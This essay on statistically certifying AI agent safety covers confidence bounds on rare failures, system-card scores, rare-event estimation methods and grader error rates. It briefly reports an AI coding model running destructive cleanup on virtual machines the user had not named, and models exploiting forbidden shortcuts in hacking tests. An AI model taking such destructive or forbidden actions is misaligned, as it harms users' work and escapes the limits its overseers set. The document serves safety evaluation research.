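A requirement that an agent pass 95% of its tests permits very different failure rates depending on the number of tests. If the agent passes 19 of 20, its failure rate could be as high as 21.6%, at 95% confidence. If it passes 950 of 1,000, that upper bound falls to about 6.3%. The score also means little until we know which conversations the developer tested.

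Each test set behind the scores OpenAI published in October 2025 contained more than 1,000 conversations, but the conversations came from an unusual population. An automated grader judged whether the responses complied with the behavior OpenAI wanted.

| Test set | GPT-5, August 2025 version | GPT-5, October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other mental health concerns | 27% compliant | 92% compliant |
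| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

A score of 91% on 1,000 conversations has little sampling error and puts the failure rate on similar conversations below about 11%. But, as OpenAI warned, error rates on these deliberately difficult tests do not represent average traffic, so the 9% failure rate is not comparable to a tolerated rate of 0.1% for ordinary users in crisis. Difficult tests are still useful for measuring progress, because versions that all score 99.9% on an easy test are hard to tell apart.

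OpenAI also estimated that noncompliant responses about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65% in real traffic, but did not publish the starting rate. A 65% reduction would bring a failure rate of 0.2% down to 0.07%, which is within the limit in the running example, but would bring a rate of 2% down only to 0.7%, seven times the limit.

### Failures that should block release on their own

A rule that allows two failures in 628 conversations counts every failure equally. If one of those failures was the agent telling a suicidal user how to carry out a plan, many people would object to releasing the agent, however well it did overall. They have a strong argument, because the developer now knows about a specific danger and may be able to find its cause. Releasing the agent without a fix is therefore harder to defend than releasing it with a risk that nobody has found.

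OpenAI had to make a decision of this kind about GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also works as a coding agent. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that during internal use, the model ran a destructive cleanup on three virtual machines that the user had not named, and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI found that the model took such severe actions more often than its predecessor did. It released the model, describing the absolute rates as low and advising users to supervise the model's work.

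Blocking release after any severe failure gives developers a reason to test less. Suppose an agent fails severely in 0.01% of conversations. A suite of 299 tests would block its release 3% of the time, and a suite of 29,956 would block it 95% of the time.

A developer can avoid this by treating severe failures as a separate category, with a lower tolerated rate, a number of tests set in advance, and no failures allowed. When a severe failure occurs, the developer should rerun that scenario many times. If the agent fails in 40 of 100 reruns, it has a defect that the developer can look for and repair before running a fresh test. If the agent never fails again in 10,000 reruns, there may be no specific fault to repair, but it has still failed the test. The developer can then only collect more evidence about how often such failures happen.

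A rule that covers only explicit encouragement or instructions would miss some severe failures. Transluce found almost no cases in which newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide. Most of the few cases of practical help were ordinary writing tasks, such as drafting a farewell note to the user's loved ones.

### Many categories at once

Developers usually test several kinds of situation, such as self-harm, psychosis, eating disorders and medical emergencies. Suppose a developer tests twenty categories, tolerates a failure rate of 1% in each, and runs 299 tests per category. How testing this many categories affects the error rates depends on what the developer does with the results.

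If the developer releases the agent only when all twenty categories pass, the risk of releasing a bad agent does not increase, because an agent that is bad in even one category has at most a 5% chance of passing that category's test. But a good agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% in every category has only about a 0.25% chance of passing all twenty tests, even though it has a 74% chance of passing each one. If each test instead uses 913 conversations and allows up to four failures, for a total of 18,260 conversations, the risk of releasing a bad agent is still at most 5%, and the same good agent passes all twenty about 95% of the time.

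A developer may instead issue a separate certificate for each category that passes, or switch on the agent only for those topics. An agent that fails 1% of the time in all twenty categories would pass at least one of them by luck about 64% of the time. To be 95% confident that every certificate is correct, the developer can divide the 5% risk of error equally among the twenty categories. Each certificate then requires 99.75% confidence, which takes 597 tests without a failure instead of 299.

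Transluce measured 14 behaviors in 77 variants of AI models, which makes 1,078 rates if every variant has a result for every behavior. If each rate had its own 95% upper bound, about 54 of those bounds could be too low by chance.

A test for whether a new version has become worse can allow more false alarms in order to catch more real declines, since a false alarm mostly takes up staff time. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI tested for changes between versions at the 10% significance level and did not correct for the number of categories. With twenty categories and no real changes, this method would produce about two false alarms on average. Even so, a category without a significant change may have become worse, especially if it contains few failures.

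### Testing again after a failure

Repeated attempts make a false pass more likely even when every test is fresh. An agent exactly at the tolerated rate, with a 5% chance of passing each test, has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

If the developer retests an unchanged agent, it should combine the results from every round. An agent with a 1% failure rate would produce about 15 failures in five rounds of 299 tests, and those failures would still count even if one round were clean. If the developer has repaired the agent between attempts, the earlier results no longer describe it, so the developer has to divide the 5% risk among the planned attempts. With five attempts and a tolerated failure rate of 1%, each attempt requires 459 tests without a failure. Allowing a few failures from the beginning also helps, because fewer good agents need a second attempt.

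Rerunning the same scenarios can also turn a fail into a pass. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same harmful prompts in 20 runs with different random seeds and temperatures. A single run agreed with the majority verdict on a prompt 92.5% of the time, so one run would mislabel about 7.5% of prompts. The paper recommends at least three runs per prompt.

Scoring each prompt by the majority result of its runs makes the score more stable, but it is a poor basis for a certificate about rare failures. A model that gives a dangerous answer in nine of 20 runs would count as safe on that prompt. Certification should count every failed run and allow for the similarity between runs of the same scenario.

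### The bar in OpenAI's system cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and safety when it releases the model. OpenAI's cards contain many test scores but describe the standard for release mostly in words. In the GPT-5.6 card, for example, OpenAI forecast that violations of its rules on sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of the model's replies. It wrote that the model "meets our safety bar in this area" but did not say what rate would have been too high.

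The scores suggest that OpenAI does not apply a simple minimum to these tests or require each version to match the last. In tests with simulated users, OpenAI measured the share of the model's messages that complied with its policy on self-harm:

| Model | Compliant messages in simulated self-harm conversations |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 97.7% |
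| GPT-5.5 | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.6% |

A pass mark of 90% would have stopped the last two. Similarly, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% on OpenAI's mental health test, compared with 94.4% for the version it replaced. If that test still had about 1,000 conversations, the decline was too large to be chance. These results don't prove that the releases were mistakes, because the tests are deliberately hard and a lower score may correspond to a very small change in ordinary use. But without a stated limit, an outsider can't tell which decline would have been too large.

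OpenAI appears to have internal limits. The GPT-5.2 card reports that the automated grader wrongly failed some responses in a test with images related to self-harm. After staff examined the failures by hand, OpenAI concluded that the model "meets safety launch requirements". Checking the failures was sensible, but a review limited to failures can only improve the score. A fair review would also include a sample of the passes, since the grader may have missed failures there.

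OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to the form of a certificate because it gives 95% confidence intervals for a set of tests in which attackers try to talk the model into helping with something harmful. In a separate test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and placed forbidden shortcuts nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcuts in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI warned that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

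Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra took destructive actions in 0.0% of tests set in realistic workplaces. The table does not include the number of tests, which is needed to calculate an upper bound on the true rate.

Independent testing at its present scale could not certify the 0.1% limit in the running example either. Transluce ran an average of about 650 conversations with each model variant. If all of them were statistically independent and none contained a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.5%. But they came from only 157 simulated users, and counting each user once would raise the bound to 1.9%.

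## Can rare failures be estimated with fewer tests?

The zero-failure rule uses only whether each test conversation failed. Several newer methods also measure how likely a failure was, even when none happened. They can estimate the rates of some very rare failures from a few hundred samples, but they rely on assumptions that the zero-failure rule doesn't need.

### What a single reply hides

A language model's replies are partly random, so the same input can get a good reply one time and a bad one the next. The elicitation probability of an input, p, is the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behavior. If p is 1%, a tester who sends the input once has a 99% chance of missing the behavior.

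The conditional failure rate q is the average of p over all inputs in a situation. An agent with q = 0.1% might fail one time in 1,000 on every input, or every time on one input in 1,000. The correlation between repeated runs, ρ, is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one reply per request. They used 313 harmful requests, such as how to write a scam email, with no special wording to get around the models' safeguards. For each request, they collected one "greedy" reply, in which the model always picks its most likely next word, and then 10,000 randomly sampled replies. A language model judged which replies were harmful.

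| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are percentages of requests, not replies. If p were 0.03% for each of the 74% of requests in Llama-3.1-8B's row, sending all 313 requests once would produce harmful replies to about 0.02% of them on average. Drawing so many replies also gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged two in every 100,000 harmless replies, those errors alone could produce a result like Olmo's 17.9%.

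### Forecasting from the ten riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used elicitation probabilities to predict what happens when a model receives far more queries than its developer tested. They assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, and they forecast three quantities:

- the worst-query risk, which is the highest p among the later queries;
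- the behavior frequency, which is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold;
- the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one bad reply if the model answers each query once.

The aggregate risk can be high even if the risk from each query is low. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.001% chance of producing a bad reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63%.

The forecast of the worst-query risk has four steps:

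1. Estimate p for each of the m test queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find S, the share of test queries that score at least that high, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
4. Among n later queries, the worst should lie near S = 1/n. The line gives its score as ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

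(The paper prints the formula for ψ with the wrong sign in front of b.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which log S falls along a straight line at high scores.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the fitted line gives p = 0.0001% at S = 1/100 and p = 0.001% at S = 1/1,000. These two points give a ≈ −12.63 and b ≈ −37.77, and the developer can extend the line.

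| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.626 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.443 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | −2.261 | 0.0068% |
| 100,000 | −2.079 | 0.034% |

If we write p as 10^(−k), going from 100 to 1,000 queries reduces k from 6 to 5, and every further tenfold increase multiplies k by 5/6 again. The worst of 100,000 queries would then get a bad reply about once in 3,000 tries, or 0.034% of the time. Small errors in the line grow as the developer extends it. If p at 1,000 queries were 0.002% instead of 0.001%, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.13%, almost four times as high.

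Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries seeking information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. To save computation, in most of these experiments they calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of sampling replies. Using 100 to 1,000 test queries, they forecast the highest risk from any single query among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

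The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% were typically wrong by a factor of more than 3,000. A smaller experiment, closer to real use, drew at least 100 replies to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst p would exceed 50%.

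Developers can use this kind of forecast to anticipate a risk that testing has not yet revealed, but not as the upper bound in a certificate. A 95% bound can be too low at most 5% of the time, and these forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues also give no margin of error for the forecasts, leaving that to future work.

The method also requires the riskiest inputs to form a regular tail. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the model fail every time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including one, so the ten highest scores will probably not reveal the problem. Among 100,000 later queries, there is an 86% chance that at least one contains the phrase. If one does, the worst-query risk is 100%, not the 0.034% in the table. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make tails more regular by fine-tuning a model so that the forecasting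 line fits its riskiest cases better. That might help with failures in the training data, but not with a phrase nobody has tried.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Measuring p by drawing replies is expensive. If p is 0.01%, a tester needs 10,000 replies to see one failure on average. Importance sampling, an old statistical technique, reduces this cost. Angell and colleagues draw replies from an altered version of the model that fails much more often, then correct for the alteration. For k replies to the same input, the estimate is

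p̂ = (1/k) × Σ w(x) × h(x), summed over the k replies

w(x) = probability that the original model writes x / probability that the altered model writes x

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge finds reply x harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model gives 100 harmful replies out of 500, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful reply then has a weight of 0.0005, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.01%. If the tester had drawn 500 replies from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

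Angell and colleagues make the altered model by comparing the original model's internal activity on contrasting sets of examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. They use the difference to shift that activity toward unsafe behavior as the model writes. A stronger shift produces more failures but makes the replies less typical of the original model. They therefore blend the two models' word probabilities, or let the original model finish replies that the altered one began, and choose the settings that should give the steadiest estimates.

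The method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For example, it could estimate a rate near 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, and the reduction in replies was larger for rarer failures.

The comparison is less reliable at the lowest rates, because plain sampling used only 10,000 replies per request. One failure in 10,000 is compatible with any rate from about 0.0003% to 0.056%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) provides a better check, because it mostly covers events whose probabilities could be calculated precisely by another method, such as whether a particular word appears in a short text. Some were as rare as one in a billion. The paper's method, which retrains the altered model instead of shifting its activity, was on average more than 800 times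 as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, about 95% of the estimates for such events were within a factor of 16 of the true value.

### When the weights mislead

The number of harmful replies can give a false impression of precision. In the example above, all 100 had the same weight. Suppose instead that 99 of them have a weight of 0.0001 and one has a weight of 0.0401. The estimate is still 0.01%, but 80% of it comes from a single reply. For weighted samples, the effective sample size is

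(Σ w)² / Σ w²

which is 100 for the equal weights and about 1.6 for the unequal ones. A developer should report this number next to the estimate.

A large effective sample size doesn't prove that the estimate is good, though. Suppose an agent can fail a user in crisis in two ways, by giving dangerous instructions or by overlooking a hint of suicide. For a certain message, each has a probability of 0.005%, so the true p is 0.01%. The altered model gives dangerous instructions 20% of the time but overlooks hints no more often than the original.

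If a developer samples 500 replies from the altered model, there is a 97.5% chance that none of them overlooks the hint, and the estimate will then be about 0.005%, half the true value. In the other 2.5% of cases, a reply that overlooks the hint appears with a weight near 1 and raises the estimate to about 0.2%, 20 times the true value. Statisticians call the method unbiased because these errors cancel out over many repetitions, but a single run will almost certainly give an estimate that is too low. The weights in that run would also look even, and Yang and colleagues warn that their own measure of effective sample size can miss this problem.

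One precaution is to draw some of the samples from the original distribution. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) draws most of its test inputs from the regions where a model fails most often and the rest from the ordinary mix. If half of the 500 replies came from the original model, no weight could exceed 2. But that would leave only 250 ordinary replies for detecting failures that the altered model doesn't make more common. If none appeared, such failures could still occur up to 1.2% of the time, by the zero-failure rule. The method therefore saves tests only for the kinds of failure that the developer has managed to make more common.

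In crisis conversations, many failures are omissions, such as overlooking a sign of distress in a request for a cover letter. A model altered to comply with harmful requests may be no more likely than the original to fail this way. A developer would need a version that misses such signs more often, and would have to check that it does.

### Why new scenarios are still necessary

Importance sampling can estimate p for one input with fewer tests, but the estimate may not hold even for a paraphrase of that input. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 reword each of 309 of their requests in 25 ways, without trying to defeat any safeguards. The estimated p often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

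Choosing the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect of rewording, but plain sampling confirmed that the effect is large. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply in 100 tries to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. A scenario with one fixed opening message therefore provides little evidence about users who would word the same request differently. Simulated users reduce this problem somewhat, because their wording can vary between runs.

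Neither measuring each scenario precisely nor rerunning the same scenarios reduces the number of scenarios needed for a certificate. To tighten the bound, the developer has to test more scenarios or assume something about the untested ones, such as that they follow the straight line Jones and colleagues use.

Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches. They estimated p for all 7,725 rewordings and used 30% of the estimates to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the task was probably easier than predicting risk for a real release. They describe splitting the rewordings at random, which would put versions of nearly every request in both groups. The test would then show that the method can predict risk for new wordings of the same requests, but not that it can do so for new requests.

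### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

Red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, usually search for a failure instead of estimating how often it happens. One bad reply proves the failure is possible and may be all a developer needs to find and fix the cause, but it doesn't show how often users will encounter the problem. Suppose a search finds a message that always makes the assistant in the running example fail. If one crisis user in 1,000 writes something similar, that alone brings the failure rate to the tolerated 0.1%. If only one in 10 million does, the failure will happen about once every 13 years.

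A search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate, and neither does a passed checklist. Jones and colleagues point out that optimization can miss failures that matter in practice and turn up others that are too rare to matter.

Testers can sometimes estimate a failure rate without finding a single failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, illustrate this with a hash function, which scrambles its input so that the output looks random. Suppose a program misbehaves only when the hash of its input ends in nine zeros. Anyone who reads the code can see that about one input in a billion will trigger the misbehavior, even though nobody can work backward to find such an input.

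Wu and Hilton studied very small language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's first choice, with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. One group of methods applies importance sampling to inputs, whereas Angell and colleagues apply it to replies. These methods search for inputs that produce the token and reweight them by how common they are. Another group records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the activity that would produce the token, without having to find an input that does so.

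The two approaches tend to err in opposite directions. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that the input search often finds nothing for the rarest words and returns an estimate of zero, while the leading extrapolation method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate. They conclude that the best choice depends on which error is more harmful, and that overestimates may be reasonable in an audit for catastrophic risks. The same reasoning applies to a certificate, because an estimate of zero from a failed search would be especially misleading there.

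Methods that search over replies can also miss very rare events. The method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* changes a reply in small steps, guided by a score. When Yang and colleagues applied it to events rarer than about one in 100,000, they found none.

### Extending the methods to whole conversations

Most of these experiments estimate the risk in one reply, but a conversation with a user in crisis may contain twenty. Angell and colleagues propose a formula for whole conversations but have not tested it. A simulated user writes one side, the altered model writes the other, and the weight of the conversation is the product of the weights of the model's replies. The simulated user's messages need no weights because the same simulated user would write to either model. The formula therefore estimates the failure rate with simulated users, who may differ from real ones.

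Multiplying the weights of a conversation's replies can quickly make the totals uneven across conversations. Suppose each reply's weight is, by chance, either double or half its typical value. After twenty replies, about half of the conversations will have a total weight at least 16 times higher or lower than is typical, and a few conversations will dominate the estimate. Yang and colleagues describe the same problem within a single text, where small differences build up from word to word. Their work is motivated by agents that might delete a database or leak data, but the longest texts in their main tests had only 50 tokens (words or parts of words).

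Splitting methods do not require an altered model. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 simulated crisis conversations, and in 50 of them the agent does not respond to the user's first hint. The developer continues each of those 50 conversations in 20 different ways, and 20 of the 1,000 continuations end in failure. The estimated failure rate is 5% × 2%, or 0.1%. Running only complete conversations, the developer would have needed about 20,000 to find 20 failures.

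This works only if most failures pass through the chosen warning stage. If the 20 failures come from only two or three of the 50 conversations, they also contain much less information than 20 independent failures.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to partly written replies. The method uses the model's internal activity to estimate which replies are likely to end in a failure, and draws more samples from those.

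*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying whole conversations, using records of 20-turn exchanges in which one language model tried to talk Llama-3.1-8B into giving harmful replies. The method scores how close each reply is to a failure, raises the threshold in stages, and multiplies the probabilities of passing from one stage to the next to estimate the failure rate. On average, the estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6%. But the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%, so the result shows agreement only within that wider margin.

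*SCARCE* also offers a statistical guarantee that, at 95% confidence, its estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. This limits how much the estimate can overstate the failure rate, but a safety certificate needs a limit on how much the estimate can understate it.

In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues applied their method to a different style of attack. The error was about 42% without recalibration and 2.9% after they recalibrated with labeled examples of the new style. A developer can't recalibrate this way before release for a kind of user that nobody has yet observed. Wang and colleagues also model the user population very simply. They multiply the failure rate under attack by an assumed share of attackers, which is π × q with a guess in place of π.

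*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, by Pernice and Aranguri, describes a method that may be easier to apply to conversations. They blend a model with a less safe version of itself, measure the failure rate at blends where failures are common, and extrapolate to the original model. For example, if the model fails 10% of the time when the blend is 40% original and 1% when it is 60% original, they would extrapolate to 0.1% at 80% and 0.01% for the original. The method needs only a pass or fail for each run, so a developer could apply it to complete conversations without multiplying any weights. Pernice and Aranguri suggest this use but have not tested it.

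Pernice and Aranguri's saving of up to 30 times comes from a task that is easier than measuring a rate. They took harmful prompts that the small model Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row, and tested how well their method could pick out those the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. A method can rank prompts by risk well and still get the rates wrong. The straight-line trend is also only an observation about this model and its altered version, and they say it may not hold elsewhere.

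Many developers can't use these methods because they build their agents on another company's model and can't access its internal activity or a less safe version of it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates rare failures without this access, and tests its method on ten open-weight models and two frontier models. The failure it studies is extreme resource consumption, which a program can measure directly, whereas a missed hint of suicide is much harder to score.

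To sample from an altered model that uses tools, a developer has to let it act, and it will take destructive actions more often than the original. The developer would therefore have to run it in an isolated copy of the real system, and the estimate would apply to real use only if the copy responded to the agent as the real system does.

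## How much do grading errors matter when failures are rare?

The bounds so far assume that the grader flags every failure and nothing else, but no real grader is that accurate. A few mistakes change the measured rate only slightly when failures are common, but if they are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real failures.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A grader's sensitivity is the share of true failures it flags. Its specificity is the share of good conversations it passes, so its false-alarm rate is 100% minus its specificity.

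Suppose a developer runs 100,000 conversations, and 10 of them contain failures. The grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, so it flags 8 of the failures and about 100 of the good conversations. The measured failure rate is then 0.108%, almost eleven times the true rate of 0.01%. The running example tolerates a rate of 0.1%, so an agent that fails at a tenth of the limit would appear to exceed it.

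| True failure rate | Flagged conversations per 100,000 | Measured rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,090 | 8.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 899 | 0.90% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 180 | 0.18% | 44% |
| 0.01% | 108 | 0.108% | 7% |

This grader overestimates an agent's failure rate when the true rate is below about 0.5% and underestimates it when the true rate is higher. That threshold depends only on the grader's two error rates.

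### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the grader's error rates are known, the developer can correct for them. The flagged conversations are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × q + (1 − specificity) × (1 − q)

Solving for q gives

q = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In the example, the formula gives (0.00108 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.01%, which is the true failure rate.

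The grader's specificity is hard to measure precisely enough. Suppose the grader flags none of 1,000 conversations that people have checked and found to be good. By the zero-failure rule, its false-alarm rate could still be 0.3%, which would produce 300 false alarms in 100,000 conversations. All 108 flags could be false, and the agent might not have failed at all. If the false-alarm rate is really zero, all 108 flags are real and q is about 0.135%, which is over the limit.

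Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected estimate. If r is the flagged share, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the variance is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − q)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + q² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of conversations in the test, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of good and failed conversations that people labeled to measure the grader. When q is tiny, the last term almost disappears, so most of the labeling effort should go to good conversations. In the example, people would have to label about 600,000 good conversations to keep the middle term's contribution to the error within ±0.01 percentage points at 95% confidence. Even if the developer knew the specificity exactly, chance would change the number of flags by about 20 in either direction, more than the 8 real failures among them.

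*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the same limit when it uses the correction to estimate how many pairs of peer-review comments are similar. The classifier's specificity was 91 out of 94, or 96.8%, so the analysis sets the estimate to zero whenever the classifier flags less than 3.2% of pairs. A safety test with that specificity could not measure a failure rate of 0.1%.

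Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a pass rule. They first convert the tolerated failure rate into a limit on the flagged share:

limit = false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × tolerated rate

For the grader in the example and a tolerated failure rate of 0.1%, the limit on the share of conversations flagged is 0.18%. Feng and colleagues then lower this limit to allow for chance in the test and uncertainty about the grader's error rates. If the developer estimated those rates from 20 failures and 1,000 good conversations, the limit for a 100,000-conversation test falls to 0.014%. Even a perfect agent would almost certainly be rejected, because the grader would flag about 0.1% of its conversations by mistake. With 100,000 labeled good conversations, the limit would be 0.149% and a perfect agent would nearly always pass, but a developer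 who can label that many conversations by hand hardly needs an automatic grader. The method is more practical for higher failure rates (one of their simulations tolerates 25%), and Feng and colleagues warn that its approximations may be imprecise when failures are rare.

A grader's error rates measured on one model may also be wrong for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured graders by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Fiedler found that using one model's error rates to correct both models' results can make the worse model appear better with high confidence. A developer who reuses error rates measured on an earlier version of an agent could make the same mistake. Methods that combine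 a small human-graded sample with a large automatically graded one work better with weak graders, but they need human labels for each new model.

### Reviewing the flagged conversations

When failures are rare, it is usually better to have people read every flagged conversation. In the example, they would read 108 conversations and confirm 8 failures. If the reviewers are right, this removes the false alarms, and the developer no longer needs to know the grader's specificity.

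People who review only the flagged conversations won't find the two failures that the grader missed. Checking a random sample of the unflagged conversations would hardly help, because a sample of 1,000 would have only a 2% chance of including either one. Even if the sample contained no failures, the unflagged conversations could still contain about 300.

The developer therefore has to measure sensitivity separately, using conversations already known to contain failures. If the tests find no failures, the developer must divide the upper bound on q by the sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 80%, 3,000 tests with no failures found support a bound of 0.125% instead of 0.1%, and a 0.1% bound requires 3,744 tests instead of 2,995.

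A grader that catches 20 out of 20 known failures has a sensitivity above 86%, at 95% confidence, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. Both the sensitivity and the failure rate q are uncertain, so to keep 95% confidence overall, the developer can allow a 2.5% risk of error for each. The lower bound on sensitivity is then 83%, and the 3,000 clean tests support an upper bound on q of about 0.15%.

The known failures also have to resemble those the agent might produce. Testing the grader on 20 replies with explicit suicide instructions gives little evidence of whether it would notice an agent overlooking a hint in a request for a cover letter. If the developer found the 20 failures by reading conversations that the same grader had flagged, the grader is guaranteed a perfect score, no matter how many other failures it misses.

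### How accurate are current graders?

Some language-model graders raise too many false alarms to measure a rare failure. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested whether models give overconfident answers to clinical questions when information is missing. The main grader, GPT-5.4-nano, flagged 44% of a sample of 120 responses as unsafe, while a majority of the reviewing physicians considered only 6.7% unsafe. On a second sample, chosen without looking at any grader's verdicts, it flagged all six responses that the physicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of those they considered safe. Applying those error rates to the first sample gives an impossible corrected failure rate of about −2%.

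The choice of grader also changed how much a safety measure seemed to help. Afrasyab compared ordinary prompts with prompts that told the model to check whether it had enough evidence. The new prompts reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4-nano graded the answers, but by 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers. Two physicians reviewed 46 responses that only GPT-5.4-nano had flagged and considered all of them safe.

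Other graders are too lenient. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated 69% of 88 conversations as "strong", while two medically trained annotators, after settling their disagreements, rated 48% that way. The reported agreement of 86% is inflated because it counts the grader as right if it matched either annotator.

For suicide risk, the most relevant measurements come from an earlier version of VERA-MH. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. Four language-model graders rated the same conversations and caught between 77% and 85% of the cases that the clinicians' consensus placed in the worst category, "High Potential for Harm". If a grader catches only 77% of failures, an upper bound of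 0.1% on the failure rate would rise to about 0.13%.

False alarms were a bigger problem. GPT-4o chose the worst category in about 6% of comparisons where the clinician gave an acceptable rating. At that rate, a test with 3,000 acceptable ratings would produce about 180 false alarms. Rerunning the same grader would remove few of them, because each model gave very similar ratings every time.

High agreement with clinicians doesn't prove that a grader catches failures. If one conversation in 100 contains a failure, a grader that passes everything is right 99% of the time. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its grader matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items in mental-health conversations, and on 100% of items about clinical judgment. But the models on its leaderboard averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgment, so there may have been very few failures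 for the grader to miss. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of harmful counseling, the grader agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of samples. Corrected for chance, agreement was only 0.33 to 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Grading errors also change the estimate of q for Ash, the mental-health chatbot. The earlier figure of 0.38% assumed that all 800 conversations flagged by a language model involved real risk. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians review 600 random conversations without seeing which ones the model had flagged. The clinicians found that six of them (1%) involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. That suggests about 200 in the full sample of 20,000, which would make q about 1.5%, four times the earlier figure.

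This estimate is rough too, because it depends on only six conversations. The language model had flagged all six, but its sensitivity could still be as low as 54%. Ash provided crisis resources in all six, so the zero-failure rule shows only that q is below 39%.

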